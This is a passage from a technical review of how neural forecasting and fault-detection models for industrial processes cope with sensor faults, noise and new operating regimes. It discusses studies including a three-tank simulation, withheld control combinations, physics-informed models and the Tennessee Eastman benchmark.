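Three of the scenarios are perturbations. One triples the sensor noise, and another varies the length of the phases. In the third, which tests sensor faults, half the windows contain one wildly wrong reading and the other half have a dead sensor.

The four new regimes are the 50% rise in flows, filling Tank 1 while Tank 3 empties, that same combination with an extra phase of constant levels (the "pause" in the table), and mixing all three tanks at once.

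The table gives each model's MSE before any retraining.

| Model | Clean | Sensor faults | Triple noise | Uneven phases | Scaled flows | Merged phases | Merged, with pause | Three-tank mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.32 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 6.01 | 1.27 | 6.02 |
| GRU | 0.33 | 2.97 | 2.48 | 0.92 | 10.27 | 4.79 | 1.28 | 9.65 |
| GRU-AR | 0.28 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 0.89 | 14.80 | 2.56 | 1.32 | 8.12 |
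| TCN | 0.38 | 5.65 | 2.77 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 2.52 | 8.28 |
| TCN-FAE | 0.34 | 4.02 | 2.40 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 6.47 | 1.71 | 7.21 |
| Transformer | 0.38 | 15.55 | 3.78 | 1.28 | 13.06 | 4.13 | 1.51 | 9.45 |
| Transformer-CE | 0.37 | 8.78 | 3.40 | 1.04 | 19.04 | 4.97 | 1.57 | 8.06 |

### What the faults did

Sensor faults tripled the MLP's error and multiplied the Transformer's by about 40. In one example, the Transformer got the levels of all three tanks wrong. Its forecast for Tank 2 started high, although the plant had just emptied that tank. Windmann and colleagues had kept the faults out of the last few input steps, so the most recent readings were correct, and repeating them would have started the forecast at the right level.

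The Transformer's average MSE of 15.55 may come from a mixture of good and terrible forecasts. The average would be about the same if 90 of 100 windows had the model's clean-data MSE of 0.38 and the other ten had an MSE of about 152. An engineer would want to know whether a faulty sensor makes a model always somewhat worse or occasionally useless, and the published averages don't show which.

Tripling the noise separated the models much less, probably because most of the error came from random noise in the readings they had to forecast, which no model can predict. If the team tripled the noise's standard deviation, its variance rose ninefold. Nine times the best clean error is 2.52, and four of the seven models had errors below that under the tripled noise. If this is right, the clean errors are also mostly noise, which would explain why they are so close.

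With uneven phases, some of the error is again unavoidable because the input doesn't contain the exact time of the next switch. The MLP had the lowest error in this scenario too, at 0.72.

### Where the rankings part

The MLP was the best model under sensor faults but the second worst on merged phases, with an MSE of 6.01. The Transformer was the worst under faults but the second best on merged phases, with an MSE of 4.13. The GRU had a lower error than the TCN under faults (2.97 versus 5.65) but a higher one with scaled flows (10.27 versus 1.52).

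The MLP is also the best counterexample to a general trade-off between robustness and generalisation. It had the lowest error in all three perturbation tests and in three of the four new regimes. Not all of these leads were meaningful. It beat the GRU by only 0.01 in the variant with a pause, and its error of 6.02 on three-tank mixing was the lowest of seven poor results.

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the models in the same order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's version is

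$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ equals 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For sensor faults and merged phases, the squared differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/336, or about −0.14. Windmann and colleagues did not calculate these correlations. The figures below were calculated from their published errors using the formula, and the last column shows how many of the 21 pairs of models come in the same order on both tests.

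| New regime | Rank correlation with sensor faults | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled flows | 0.46 | 14 of 21 |
| Merged phases | −0.14 | 9 of 21 |
| Merged phases, with pause | 0.64 | 15 of 21 |
| Three-tank mixing | 0.39 | 14 of 21 |

With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. They are compatible with either a moderate positive relationship or none. For comparison, the ranking under sensor faults has a correlation of 0.89 with both the ranking under triple noise and the ranking for uneven phases. So the perturbation tests agree well with one another but less well with the regime tests.

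Results are hardly consistent across the regime tests. The correlation between scaled flows and merged phases is −0.75, the lowest in the table. The GRU-AR was the best model on merged phases and the second worst on scaled flows. How well any of these models generalises depends so heavily on the new regime chosen that it would be a mistake to treat regime generalisation as a single property.

This also affects the study's own conclusion that convolutional networks can generalise to certain new situations. The two TCNs did well with scaled flows, and the TCN-FAE came second on three-tank mixing. But the TCN-FAE was the worst model on merged phases, and the TCN was the worst when the cycle included a pause. (The published table marks the TCN-FAE's 1.71 as the worst result there, but the TCN's 2.52 is higher.)

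None of these rankings has error bars, because Windmann and colleagues report one selected network per design and no spread over repeated training runs. A second GRU with the same error on clean data might behave differently when the flows are scaled. A gap such as 1.27 against 1.28 is too small to rank one design above another, and only the largest differences deserve much trust.

The limit on model size may also have disadvantaged the Transformers, which usually improve as they get larger. The team found no clear relation between size and robustness across the seven designs, but that does not show how a larger Transformer would have performed.

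### A memorised timetable

The MLP's error on merged phases, where the cycle had six phases, was 6.01. When the pause restored the cycle to seven phases, its error fell to 1.27 and it moved from sixth place to first. Every other model also improved, by between 48% and 74%, even though the pause was new to the models: the usual cycle has no phase in which all the levels stay constant. Windmann and colleagues concluded that the models had, to a significant degree, learned the cyclic structure of the simulation.

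Much of the MLP's failure therefore came from memorising the plant's usual cycle. The MLP resembles the model in the one-tank example, which works out where the plant is in its cycle and forecasts from there. It has a separate weight for every position in its 250-step window, so it may be especially good at learning such a cycle. That would also fit its good results under faults, because one dead sensor leaves most of the evidence about the plant's place in the cycle intact. The study does not test this explanation.

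A changed order of phases is a new regime, so the MLP did fail to generalise to a new regime. But the failure is little evidence of whether the MLP had learned how water flows. It is doubtful that any model could have forecast the merged phases correctly from the same input.

The usual cycle starts with filling Tank 1 and ends with emptying Tank 3, so the two phases run consecutively when the cycle repeats. Suppose the merged phase replaces them. The connecting valves are shut in both phases, so the tanks end up at the same levels whether the plant empties Tank 3 before filling Tank 1 or does both at once. The other five phases then run as usual.

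When a forecast starts just before the merged phase, the previous 250 steps contain exactly those five phases: mixing Tanks 1 and 2, mixing Tanks 2 and 3, refilling Tank 1, and the two mixing phases again. In the usual regime, the 250 steps before Tank 3 empties contain the same five phases, with the same levels apart from noise and the slow wave in the inflow. Tank 1 then stays constant while Tank 3 empties in the usual regime, but fills while Tank 3 empties in the merged phase. No model that receives only these 250 steps can therefore be right in both regimes.

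Windmann and colleagues do not make clear whether the models received the valve settings. They call the water levels "observable" and the inflows "unobservable" but do not classify the valves, and they leave the implementation details to their code repository. Past valve settings would not help here, because they are also the same in both regimes. A model would need the settings planned for the next 50 steps, which the task as the team describes it does not include. In the one-tank example, the two models that coped with the new regime did have the planned flows.

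Even the current phase can be hard to identify from water levels. In 2021, Steude and colleagues trained a network to identify the plant's phase from the last 100 steps, using a different cycle of filling, resting, mixing and emptying. The network detected phase changes late and had trouble distinguishing filling from mixing. If water levels reveal a phase only after it has begun, a forecasting model can predict the next phase only from the timetable.

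Three-tank mixing probably has the same problem. The new phase replaces separate mixing phases, so the models had no way to predict when it would occur, and it may also have shortened the cycle. The study has no variant with a pause for this scenario. The errors of 6.02 to 9.65 therefore combine the effect of the unexpected schedule change with any failure to predict how the tanks interact. To separate the two, an experimenter could give the models the planned valve settings or count only forecast steps within a phase already under way.

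### Scaled flows as a change of speed

The scaled-flow test largely avoids this difficulty because the order and length of the phases stay the same. The higher flows also make the input curves steeper, so a model has the information it needs.

It is a mild test in another respect. Multiplying every inflow and valve coefficient by 1.5 multiplies the right-hand side of each equation by 1.5. From the same starting levels, the plant follows the same curves one and a half times as fast:

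$$h_{\text{new}}(t)=h_{\text{old}}(1.5\,t)$$

Each phase still lasts 50 steps, so it goes as far as it would have gone in 75 steps at the old rates. Filling adds 50% more water. In the mixing example, the gap of 36 units closes after 40 steps, and the levels stay equal for the last ten. The curves don't match the old ones exactly over a whole cycle, because later phases start from different levels and the slow wave in the inflow does not speed up. Still, to do well here, a model has to recognise familiar curves that run faster and reach higher levels, but it doesn't have to understand any new combination of settings.

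The MLP and both TCNs did this fairly well, with errors between 0.53 and 1.52. The GRUs and Transformers had errors above 10. One possible reason is that the values in a GRU's hidden state must stay between −1 and 1. The output layer takes a weighted sum of these values, so the forecasts have a ceiling, and the GRU may never have learned to go above the usual levels. Transformers normally contain layer normalisation, which also tends to keep outputs within bounds. The MLP has ReLU units, as TCNs usually do, and these can continue a trend in a straight line. Windmann and colleagues did not test this explanation, and seven results are weak evidence for an explanation proposed after seeing them.

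A ceiling might also limit the damage from a wildly wrong reading, which could help explain why the GRU beat the TCN under sensor faults. But a ceiling alone does not make a model robust, since the Transformers did worst under these faults.

This contrast between the GRU and the TCN is the study's best evidence that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other. The larger reversal between the MLP and the Transformer on merged phases is weaker evidence, because it depends on the timetable.

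### Training on altered data

The team also trained the models further on altered copies of the standard data. They altered each copy either by adding noise or by time warping, which randomly changes the spacing of the time steps so that parts of the record run faster or slower. They then tested these models on clean data, sensor faults and merged phases.

| Model | Faults: original | Faults: noise | Faults: warping | Merged: original | Merged: noise | Merged: warping |
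|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 6.01 | 6.31 | 3.98 |
| GRU | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.59 | 4.79 | 5.64 | 2.03 |
| GRU-AR | 2.05 | 1.53 | 1.88 | 2.56 | 3.10 | 2.48 |
| TCN | 5.65 | 2.97 | 3.48 | 5.18 | 5.08 | 3.39 |
| TCN-FAE | 4.02 | 4.37 | 2.83 | 6.47 | 6.43 | 2.10 |
| Transformer | 15.55 | 9.40 | 11.58 | 4.13 | 5.48 | 2.92 |
| Transformer-CE | 8.78 | 7.66 | 12.06 | 4.97 | 5.26 | 3.99 |

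Added noise helped five of the seven models under sensor faults, most of all the TCN, whose error fell by nearly half. It also made five of the seven worse on merged phases. Four models (the MLP, the GRU-AR and both Transformers) improved under faults but got worse on merged phases. This is the closest result in the study to a trade-off caused by training, although some of the changes are tiny, such as the MLP's gain of 0.03 under faults.

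Time warping reduced the error of all seven models on merged phases. Under sensor faults, it helped the GRU-AR, both TCNs and the plain Transformer but harmed the other three models. Four models therefore improved on both tests with the same training method, which makes a necessary trade-off between the two seem unlikely.

Warping and added noise both made every model less accurate on ordinary data. Warping raised the clean error by 47% to 95%, and added noise raised it by 3% to 81%. Windmann and colleagues describe these increases as marginal, which is fair compared with the errors in the table but less so for a plant that nearly always runs normally.

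Time warping probably helped on merged phases because the controls in a warped record no longer switch exactly every 50 steps, so a model gains less from memorising when each phase starts. It may also have helped by giving the models something close to genuine data from other regimes, whereas added noise only corrupts data from the familiar one. Scaling the flows and valve coefficients only changes the plant's speed, so a stretch of record that runs faster looks just like one from a plant with higher flows and shorter phases. If this second explanation is right, warping should also help the GRUs and Transformers with scaled flows, but the study does not report that combination.

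The comparison also lacks a control group. Adding the altered copies meant extra training, and the team did not report the effect of the same amount of extra training on unaltered data. That effect was probably small, since the original training stopped only when validation error no longer fell.

### Retraining on the new regime

Most of the failures disappeared when Windmann and colleagues trained the original models further on data from each new regime. They made up to 50 passes through the new data and kept the version of each model with the lowest validation error in the new regime. The table shows the resulting test errors.

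| Model | Scaled flows | Merged phases | Merged, with pause | Three-tank mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GRU | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GRU-AR | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| TCN | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| TCN-FAE | 1.49 | 2.93 | 1.40 | 2.19 |
| Transformer | 2.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Transformer-CE | 1.66 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning improved 26 of the 28 combinations of model and regime. The GRU had the highest error on three-tank mixing, and fine-tuning reduced it from 9.65 to 0.37, so the GRU had failed for lack of the right data, not because it cannot represent the new behaviour. The MLP's error stayed at 0.53 with scaled flows, where it had done well from the start.

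The TCN-FAE was the exception. Its error with scaled flows rose from 1.28 to 1.49, and its other errors fell but stayed well above those of the other models. Most models got worse at the start of fine-tuning and then recovered quickly, whereas the TCN-FAE often plateaued. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the code at its centre may be too short, or that having to reconstruct the input hinders it.

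They also suggest that adapting a model from a related task may take fewer resources than training a new one. However, the study does not compare the fine-tuned models with new ones trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much the earlier training helped. It also does not report how well the fine-tuned models still forecast the original regime. In Göring and colleagues' oscillator experiments, retraining on one region greatly increased the error in another, so an operator who switches between two regimes would need to check for this.

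Low error after fine-tuning does not show that a model has learned the physics either. The merged regime also has a fixed cycle, and a network could memorise its six phases as it had memorised the original seven. Fine-tuning also cannot help on the day the regime changes, because someone must first run the plant in the new regime long enough to collect the data.

### A simple plant

Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that their plant is simple and predictable. It has three levels to forecast, no on/off sensors and no control loops. The lack of control loops matters when distinguishing perturbations from new regimes. In the simulation, a dead gauge does not affect the water. In a plant where a controller uses that gauge, a false reading of zero could make the controller open the inflow valve and start filling the tank. The correct forecast would then change, because the sensor fault would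 have put the process itself into an unfamiliar state.

The group's later benchmarks use recorded data but concentrate on faults. In 2025, Windmann and colleagues tested disturbances but no new process phases. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) excludes process changes and closed-loop effects from its scores.

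## Experiments that withhold combinations of control settings

The models in the tank study probably could not have predicted that the operators would merge two phases, so their errors combine the effect of the unexpected schedule with any inaccuracy in how they model the plant. An earlier study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by giving each model the future control settings along with the past readings and settings, so the model only had to predict how the system would respond. They trained networks on some combinations of settings for two controls and tested them on others. An ordinary network's error rose 14- to 30-fold, while networks that first process each control separately did much better.

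### Controls that move together

When two controls are only partly correlated, the records contain some evidence of their separate effects, but a network can still lower its training error by using one control as a stand-in for the other.

Bansal and colleagues created such a correlation on purpose in synthetic data. The first control, *u*₁, takes random values between 0 and 1, and the second follows it in part:

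$$u_2=\alpha u_1+(1-\alpha)k$$

Here *k* is another random number between 0 and 1, and α lies between 0.4 and 0.7 in training, which gives a correlation of about 0.76. Each control still covers its whole range, but some pairs never occur. For example, when *u*₁ is 1, *u*₂ is never below 0.4. The missing pairs form two triangles covering 40% of the square of possible settings, and the test uses future settings from these triangles.

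Each of the two state variables follows the same kind of equation:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)\Big[a_i+b_i\sum_{s=0}^{10}x_i(t-s)\Big]+c_{i1}\,u_1(t)\,u_1(t-10)+c_{i2}\,u_2(t)\,u_2(t-10)+d_i$$

The number *c_ij* sets how strongly control *j* affects state *i*. In scenario 1, each control affects only its own state. In scenario 2, the first control affects both states; in scenario 3, the second control does; and in scenario 4, both controls affect both states. In scenario 1, a model has learned a false dependency if its forecast of *x*₁ depends on *u*₂.

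### From one shared encoder to separate parts

In all the networks, encoders turn the recent states and controls into short lists of numbers, a transition model predicts the list for the next state, and a linear decoder converts that list into a forecast. To forecast several steps ahead, the transition model runs repeatedly on its own output, with the known control settings for each step.

The baseline has one convolutional encoder for both controls, so it can combine them from the first layer. Its transition model is a two-layer perceptron that takes all the encoded states and controls at once.

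The second design keeps the same perceptron but gives each control its own encoder, with no shared weights. Each encoder can use only one control's history, though the perceptron can still mix the controls. Separate encoders suit the synthetic data because its equation multiplies each control by its own past value and never by the other control. A shared encoder could instead use the product of *u*₁ and *u*₂, which would work fairly well as long as the two moved together.

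The structured design also replaces the perceptron. If *z_i* is the encoded state *i* and *h_i* the encoded control *i*, then

$$e^{ij}=f^{ij}(z_i,h_i),\qquad \tilde z_j=g_j(e^{1j},e^{2j})$$

A small network *f^ij* computes what the pair (state *i*, control *i*) contributes to the next value of state *j*, and *g_j* combines the contributions. To stop control 2 from affecting state 1, training only has to remove its influence from one small network, *f*²¹. The baseline uses the same hidden units for both states, so removing one false dependency can disturb the true ones. A variant of the structured design also gives each state its own decoder.

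### Results on the synthetic data

Bansal and colleagues trained each design ten times on 8,000 short segments and tested it on 2,000. The table gives the average MSE of one-step forecasts, in units of 10⁻⁵, first for combinations of control settings seen in training and then for unseen ones.

| Scenario | Baseline | Separate encoders | Structured | Structured, separate decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
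| 1 | 0.89 → 27 | 0.71 → 3.18 | 0.80 → 2.74 | 0.69 → 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.30 → 31 | 1.02 → 3.82 | 1.33 → 5.29 | 1.08 → 4.67 |
| 3 | 1.46 → 23 | 1.06 → 3.53 | 1.00 → 3.50 | 0.94 → 3.08 |
| 4 | 5.53 → 160 | 1.31 → 4.45 | 1.42 → 5.10 | 1.24 → 5.12 |

Clean error was a poor predictor of the baseline's failure. In scenario 2, the baseline was slightly better than the structured model on familiar combinations but almost six times worse on unseen ones.

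Most of the improvement came from the separate encoders. In scenarios 2 and 4, they did better on unseen combinations without the structured transition model, although the paper presents that model as its main proposal. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the table gives averages over the ten runs but no spread. Even the better designs had errors 3.3 to 4.5 times higher on unseen combinations, so none of them had recovered the equation exactly.

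### A simulated electric motor

The second experiment used a simulated three-phase permanent-magnet motor, with two voltages as controls and two currents as states. The voltages were either both positive or both negative in training and had opposite signs in the test.

For five-step forecasts, the baseline's MSE rose from 0.014 to 0.19. With separate encoders, it rose only from 0.011 to 0.015, and both structured versions also reached 0.015. In 50-step forecasts, the baseline deteriorated most, and the structured models did slightly better than separate encoders alone between steps 40 and 50.

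This test keeps the motor's speed constant within each window, so in the standard equations for this type of motor the currents respond linearly to the voltages. The baseline's failure is therefore unlikely to come from nonlinearity, although the paper stresses how complicated motors are. The failure is consistent with the finding by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear function badly when the training data leave out some directions.

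### Noise on a control that should not matter

Low error on unseen combinations does not prove that a model has learned the right dependencies. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that networks can score well on seemingly out-of-distribution tasks without learning to combine separate parts. Bansal and colleagues therefore included an intervention test. They added random noise to a future control that does not affect the state being forecast, then measured whether the error for that state grew.

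The baseline's error grew sharply with the noise. The error with separate encoders hardly changed under weak noise but rose under stronger noise, even though this design had done well on unseen combinations. The structured models were steadier, and one barely changed. The paper says this was the version with separate decoders, but its labels for the two versions are inconsistent here.

A simple case explains why this perturbation test also detects failure in a new regime. Suppose a state equals *u*₁, the two controls are always equal in the training data, and the model forecasts (1 − *b*)*u*₁ + *bu*₂. The model is exactly right in training for any *b*. Its squared errors in the two tests are

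$$\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2\text{ on }u_2:\; b^2\sigma^2,\qquad \text{unequal controls}:\; b^2(u_2-u_1)^2$$

The false weight *b* causes both errors, so a model that passes one test passes the other. If the noise is instead added to the recorded value of *u*₁ while the real setting stays the same, the error is (1 − *b*)²σ². A correct model (*b* = 0) has an error of σ², while a model that splits the weight equally (*b* = ½) has an error of σ²/4. The wrong model looks more robust because it gives less weight to *u*₁, the control that actually affects the output.

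Perturbation robustness and regime generalisation therefore go together when the perturbation acts through a false dependency the model has learned and the new regime breaks the correlation that produced that dependency. Noise on a water-level gauge might not involve the dependency.

An engineer can run the intervention test only if they know which controls are irrelevant to a state. Scenario 4 and the motor have no irrelevant controls, because both controls affect both states. The test also cannot show that a model responds correctly to the controls that do matter, so a model that always forecasts the same value would pass.

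### How far the results carry over to a plant

Both systems are small simulations with two states and two controls. The structured design pairs each state with a control, so it needs equal numbers of both, which few plants have. The study also assumes that the measurements contain the full state and that the system is deterministic. It reports no tests with state sensors that are noisy or dead, so it is unknown whether the models that generalised would also work with faulty sensors.

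The designs use the knowledge that the controls are physically independent of each other. Engineers often know this, but in a running plant the controls also respond to the states. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on learned models for planning, points out that if a controller always chooses action π(*z*) in state *z*, the training data constrain the model's forecasts only for that pair, not for any other action in the same state. For example, if a controller opens the drain whenever the tank is nearly full, separate encoders cannot reveal what a nearly full tank does with the drain shut, because they are designed to separate the controls from each other, not from the states. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic data by choosing the controls at random.

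### Dimensionless variables

Another approach is to rescale the variables so that different regimes look the same. In the one-tank equation, the level settles at *h** = (*q*/*k*)², and *τ* = *q*/*k*² is a natural unit of time. With *H* = *h*/*h** and *s* = *t*/*τ*, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=1-\sqrt H$$

The rescaled equation no longer contains the inflow or the valve coefficient. With *q* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, an empty tank takes about 104 steps to reach half of its final level of 100. If the inflow rises to 1.5, the final level is 225 and the tank takes about 156 steps to get halfway. Both regimes follow the same curve in the rescaled variables, so a model trained on the first could forecast the second if it received the values of *q* and *k*. Rescaling helps with changes of scale but not with every new combination of settings. In a plant with several valves, the ratios between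 their coefficients are dimensionless, so rescaling does not remove them, and opening a new set of valves can produce ratios absent from the training data.

Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, tested dimensionless rescaling on learned controllers for a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They trained each controller with one pole mass and length, then varied both, mostly between half and one and a half times the original values. The pendulum controller already worked over a considerable range without rescaling, and rescaling extended that range. The improvement was larger for the cart. Rescaling requires the new mass and length, which an operator may not know. The paper calls these changes "perturbations", although they alter how the system moves and therefore what the controller should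 do. Its printed formula for angular speed is not dimensionless, though this may be a misprint.

Evidence from real equipment is weaker. *EnviroPiNet* (Uzma, Cholet and colleagues, 2025) used dimensionless ratios to predict organic carbon leaving drinking-water filters. The model explained 92% of the variation in 62 test observations (*R*² = 0.92). According to the introduction, the test data came from a full-scale filter, but according to the methods section they came from a laboratory study that also supplied 54 training observations. One of the ratios divides one temperature by another, both apparently in degrees Celsius, so its value depends on where the scale puts zero.

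### Known equations inside the model

Engineers who know part of the physics can build it into the model directly. Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics*, did this for a simulated batch reactor that turns small molecules (monomer) into polymer. If *z* is the logarithm of the fraction of monomer left, their model is

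$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-k_p(T)\,\hat R(z,\mathbf u)$$

The reaction rate constant *k_p* depends on temperature *T* through a known law. A neural network uses *z* and the operating conditions **u** to estimate only *R̂*, the concentration of the reactive molecules that drive the process.

The models were trained on noisy measurements at 55 and 60 °C and tested at 70 °C with different starting concentrations. The root-mean-square error in the fraction converted was 0.68 for an ordinary network, 0.31 for a network that learned the whole differential equation, and 0.013 for the hybrid.

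The gap is very large, but the test strongly favours the hybrid. Two training batches of 25 points each are too little data for a purely data-driven model to learn the separate effects of temperature and four concentrations on the reaction. The hybrid was also given equations from the simulator that produced the data, and a real reactor would not follow them so exactly.

In *A novel framework for generalization of deep hidden physics models* (2024), Kag and Pal, at Bosch, supplied far less physics to their model of a substance that spreads and reacts along a line. They specified only that the equation contains a rate of change over time and which quantities might affect that rate, and a second network learned the rest. They trained the model on starting concentrations made of sine waves. Its average relative error was 1.9% on new sine waves and 1.25% to 8.25% on three other shapes. The error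 reached 16.8% on one of those shapes when the diffusion and reaction coefficients also changed, even though the coefficients stayed within the range used in training. The paper has no purely data-driven model for comparison, so it is unclear how much the physics helped.

Instead of putting equations in the model's structure, a physics-informed neural network adds a penalty for violating them. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, gives the usual form:

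$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda L_{\text{phys}}$$

The guide recommends always validating extrapolation by such networks and attaching uncertainty estimates. The penalty applies only at the conditions where training evaluates it, so a network can satisfy the equations there and violate them elsewhere.

*Advancing Generalization in PINNs through Latent-Space Representations* (2024) reports tests of a physics-informed model of fluid flow above its training range of Reynolds numbers (which compare a fluid's momentum with its viscosity). The model's relative error was 10.8% at a Reynolds number of 1450 and 16.5% at 1850, compared with 20.7% and 29.6% for the best competing model. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, describe poor extrapolation as common. Their method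 reduced the relative error outside the training domain by 40% on average.

How well a model generalises also depends on its design. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (2026), a review of models for electrochemical devices, calls one common type unreliable outside its training range but reports that another can handle new Reynolds numbers and longer forecasts.

### Modular networks and a different kind of noise

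The separate encoders are modular by design. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) investigates whether training alone can produce such a structure. The network had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input, while random noise disturbed its hidden units.

Noise of constant size did not lead the networks to separate the functions. Such noise penalises large weights, as noise on a linear model's inputs does, but a network can mix its inputs and unmix them later without a larger penalty. Noise that grew with a unit's activity did produce four separate pathways. Networks that started out modular were also more robust to noise and generalised better beyond their training data.

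This does not solve the problem of correlated controls, because the four inputs varied independently in training. The number of examples needed to discover the modules also grew exponentially with the number of independent parts, and too much noise made the forecasts worse.

### Tests on process equipment

Recent tests on models of process equipment often move settings beyond their training range instead of withholding combinations within it. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) tested a model on a simulated heat exchanger with the inlet velocity, inlet temperature and heating about 15% outside their training ranges. The average error rose from 0.95% to 1.34% above the ranges and 2.17% below them. The paper attributes the difference to a change in the type of flow near the lower limit. These losses are mild, though the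 settings moved only a fairly small distance outside the ranges.

*A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) compared two neural networks trained on simulations of methyl acetate production. For one output, the first network had a lower mean absolute error than the second on validation data (0.14 against 0.34) but a higher one outside the training bounds (1.4 against 0.99). Choosing the network with the lower validation error would therefore have given worse predictions of that output under new conditions.

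*Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) raises each operating parameter above its training maximum, one at a time. This shows which parameter is most sensitive, but a model could pass every such test and still fail when two parameters change together.

Unfamiliar combinations matter most when a controller uses the model to search for good settings. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), the search is expected to try sequences of commands that human operators never used. The study therefore built controllers from each candidate model and compared them, rather than choosing a model only by its error on recorded operation.

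Engineers can also vary the controls more widely before training. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) used random multilevel signals designed to cover different operating regions of a simulated chemical plant with two reactors, a separator and six inputs. Operators can seldom allow such signals in a running plant.

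## Fault and attack detectors in plants with several operating modes

In a new regime, a detector may raise an alarm when nothing is broken, misname a fault, or report a fault as normal operation. Engineers want a detector to ignore noise, flag faults and attacks, and accept normal operation in a mode absent from its training data. The last two goals are hard to combine because faults and new modes both produce readings unlike those in the training data.

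Suppose a reactor's pressure averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 2, and a detector flags any reading more than 6 units from 100. A fault that raises the pressure to 110 sets off the alarm, but so does a new recipe that runs at 110 on purpose. If engineers widen the band to 12 units, the detector accepts the recipe but misses the fault. Filtering out noise does not help, because the pressure really is 110 in both cases. To distinguish them, the detector needs other information, such as the operators' set point.

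Even a low false-alarm rate is a nuisance. A detector that checks the plant every three minutes and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings raises about five false alarms a day.

Detection also changes what counts as a perturbation. A dead gauge is a perturbation for a model that forecasts a water level, because the correct forecast stays the same, but not for a fault detector, because the correct answer changes from "normal" to "sensor fault". Noise is still a perturbation for a detector, and so is tampering that hides an attack, since the correct label is still "attack".

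### The Tennessee Eastman process

Much of fault-detection research uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that James Downs and Ernest Vogel introduced in 1993. The plant turns four gases into two liquid products, G and H, in a reactor followed by a condenser, a separator and a stripper, with a compressor that recycles gas. The simulation has six operating modes and records 41 measurements and 12 control variables, such as valve positions.

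| Mode | Ratio of G to H by mass | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 7,038 kg/h of each |
| 2 | 10/90 | 1,408 kg/h of G, 12,669 kg/h of H |
| 3 | 90/10 | 10,000 kg/h of G, 1,111 kg/h of H |
| 4 | 50/50 | Maximum rate |
| 5 | 10/90 | Maximum rate |
| 6 | 90/10 | Maximum rate |

Downs and Vogel defined 20 faults, including lost feeds, sticking valves and drifting reaction rates, and later researchers added eight. Unlike the three-tank simulation, a plant of this kind runs under control loops, which can hide a fault. If the reactor's cooling water arrives too warm, a controller can open the cooling valve further to keep the reactor at the same temperature. The fault then shows up in the valve position, but the same position may be normal in a mode that produces more heat.

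Many tests use only one operating mode. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), language models choose a diagnosis from a fixed list in which "normal" means mode 1 without a disturbance, so the list has no correct answer for a healthy run in mode 2.

### With and without data from the new mode

In *domain adaptation*, a model is trained on labelled data from the old operating modes and unlabelled data from the new one. *Domain generalisation* uses no data from the new mode, so it is the only one of the two that tests generalisation to a new regime.

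The most successful adaptation methods in the benchmark described below use optimal transport, which matches samples from the old mode to samples from the new one at the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x'_j\rVert^2$$

Here *x_i* is a labelled sample from the old mode, *x′_j* is an unlabelled sample from the new one, and *γ_ij* is the share of *x_i*'s weight matched to *x′_j*. Each sample has a fixed weight, all of which must be matched. The basic method moves each old sample to its match, keeps its label and trains a classifier on the moved samples.

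Suppose a sensor reads 0 in normal operation and 4 during a fault in the old mode, and 4 in normal operation and 8 during a fault in the new mode. If half the data in each mode are faulty, the optimal matching moves 0 to 4 and 4 to 8, and every label is correct. But if the new data are all normal, the old normal and faulty samples both move to 4, and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. The method therefore works best when faults are about as common in the new data as in the old, but a plant that has just changed its recipe will mostly produce normal data.

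A detector can also keep adapting while the plant runs, as in *TARD* (2025). Any detector that does this may gradually adapt to a slow fault and fail to flag it.

### What the 2023 benchmark found

Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, used data from some operating modes to train classifiers that identify the plant's state in another. The 29 possible states are 28 faults and "healthy". The data came from 100-hour simulations in which the fault began after 30 hours. Healthy samples cover the 30 hours before the fault, and faulty samples cover the 30 hours after it begins. The benchmark has 17,289 samples, close to 100 for each state in each mode, and uses the 34 variables that the simulation records continuously. It leaves out runs that ended in an emergency shutdown, so the faults that upset the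 plant most may be missing.

They tested 11 adaptation methods against two baselines, a "source-only" classifier trained only on labelled data from the old modes and a "target-only" classifier trained on labelled data from the new one. They present the accuracies in charts, and the text discusses which cases did better but not by how much.

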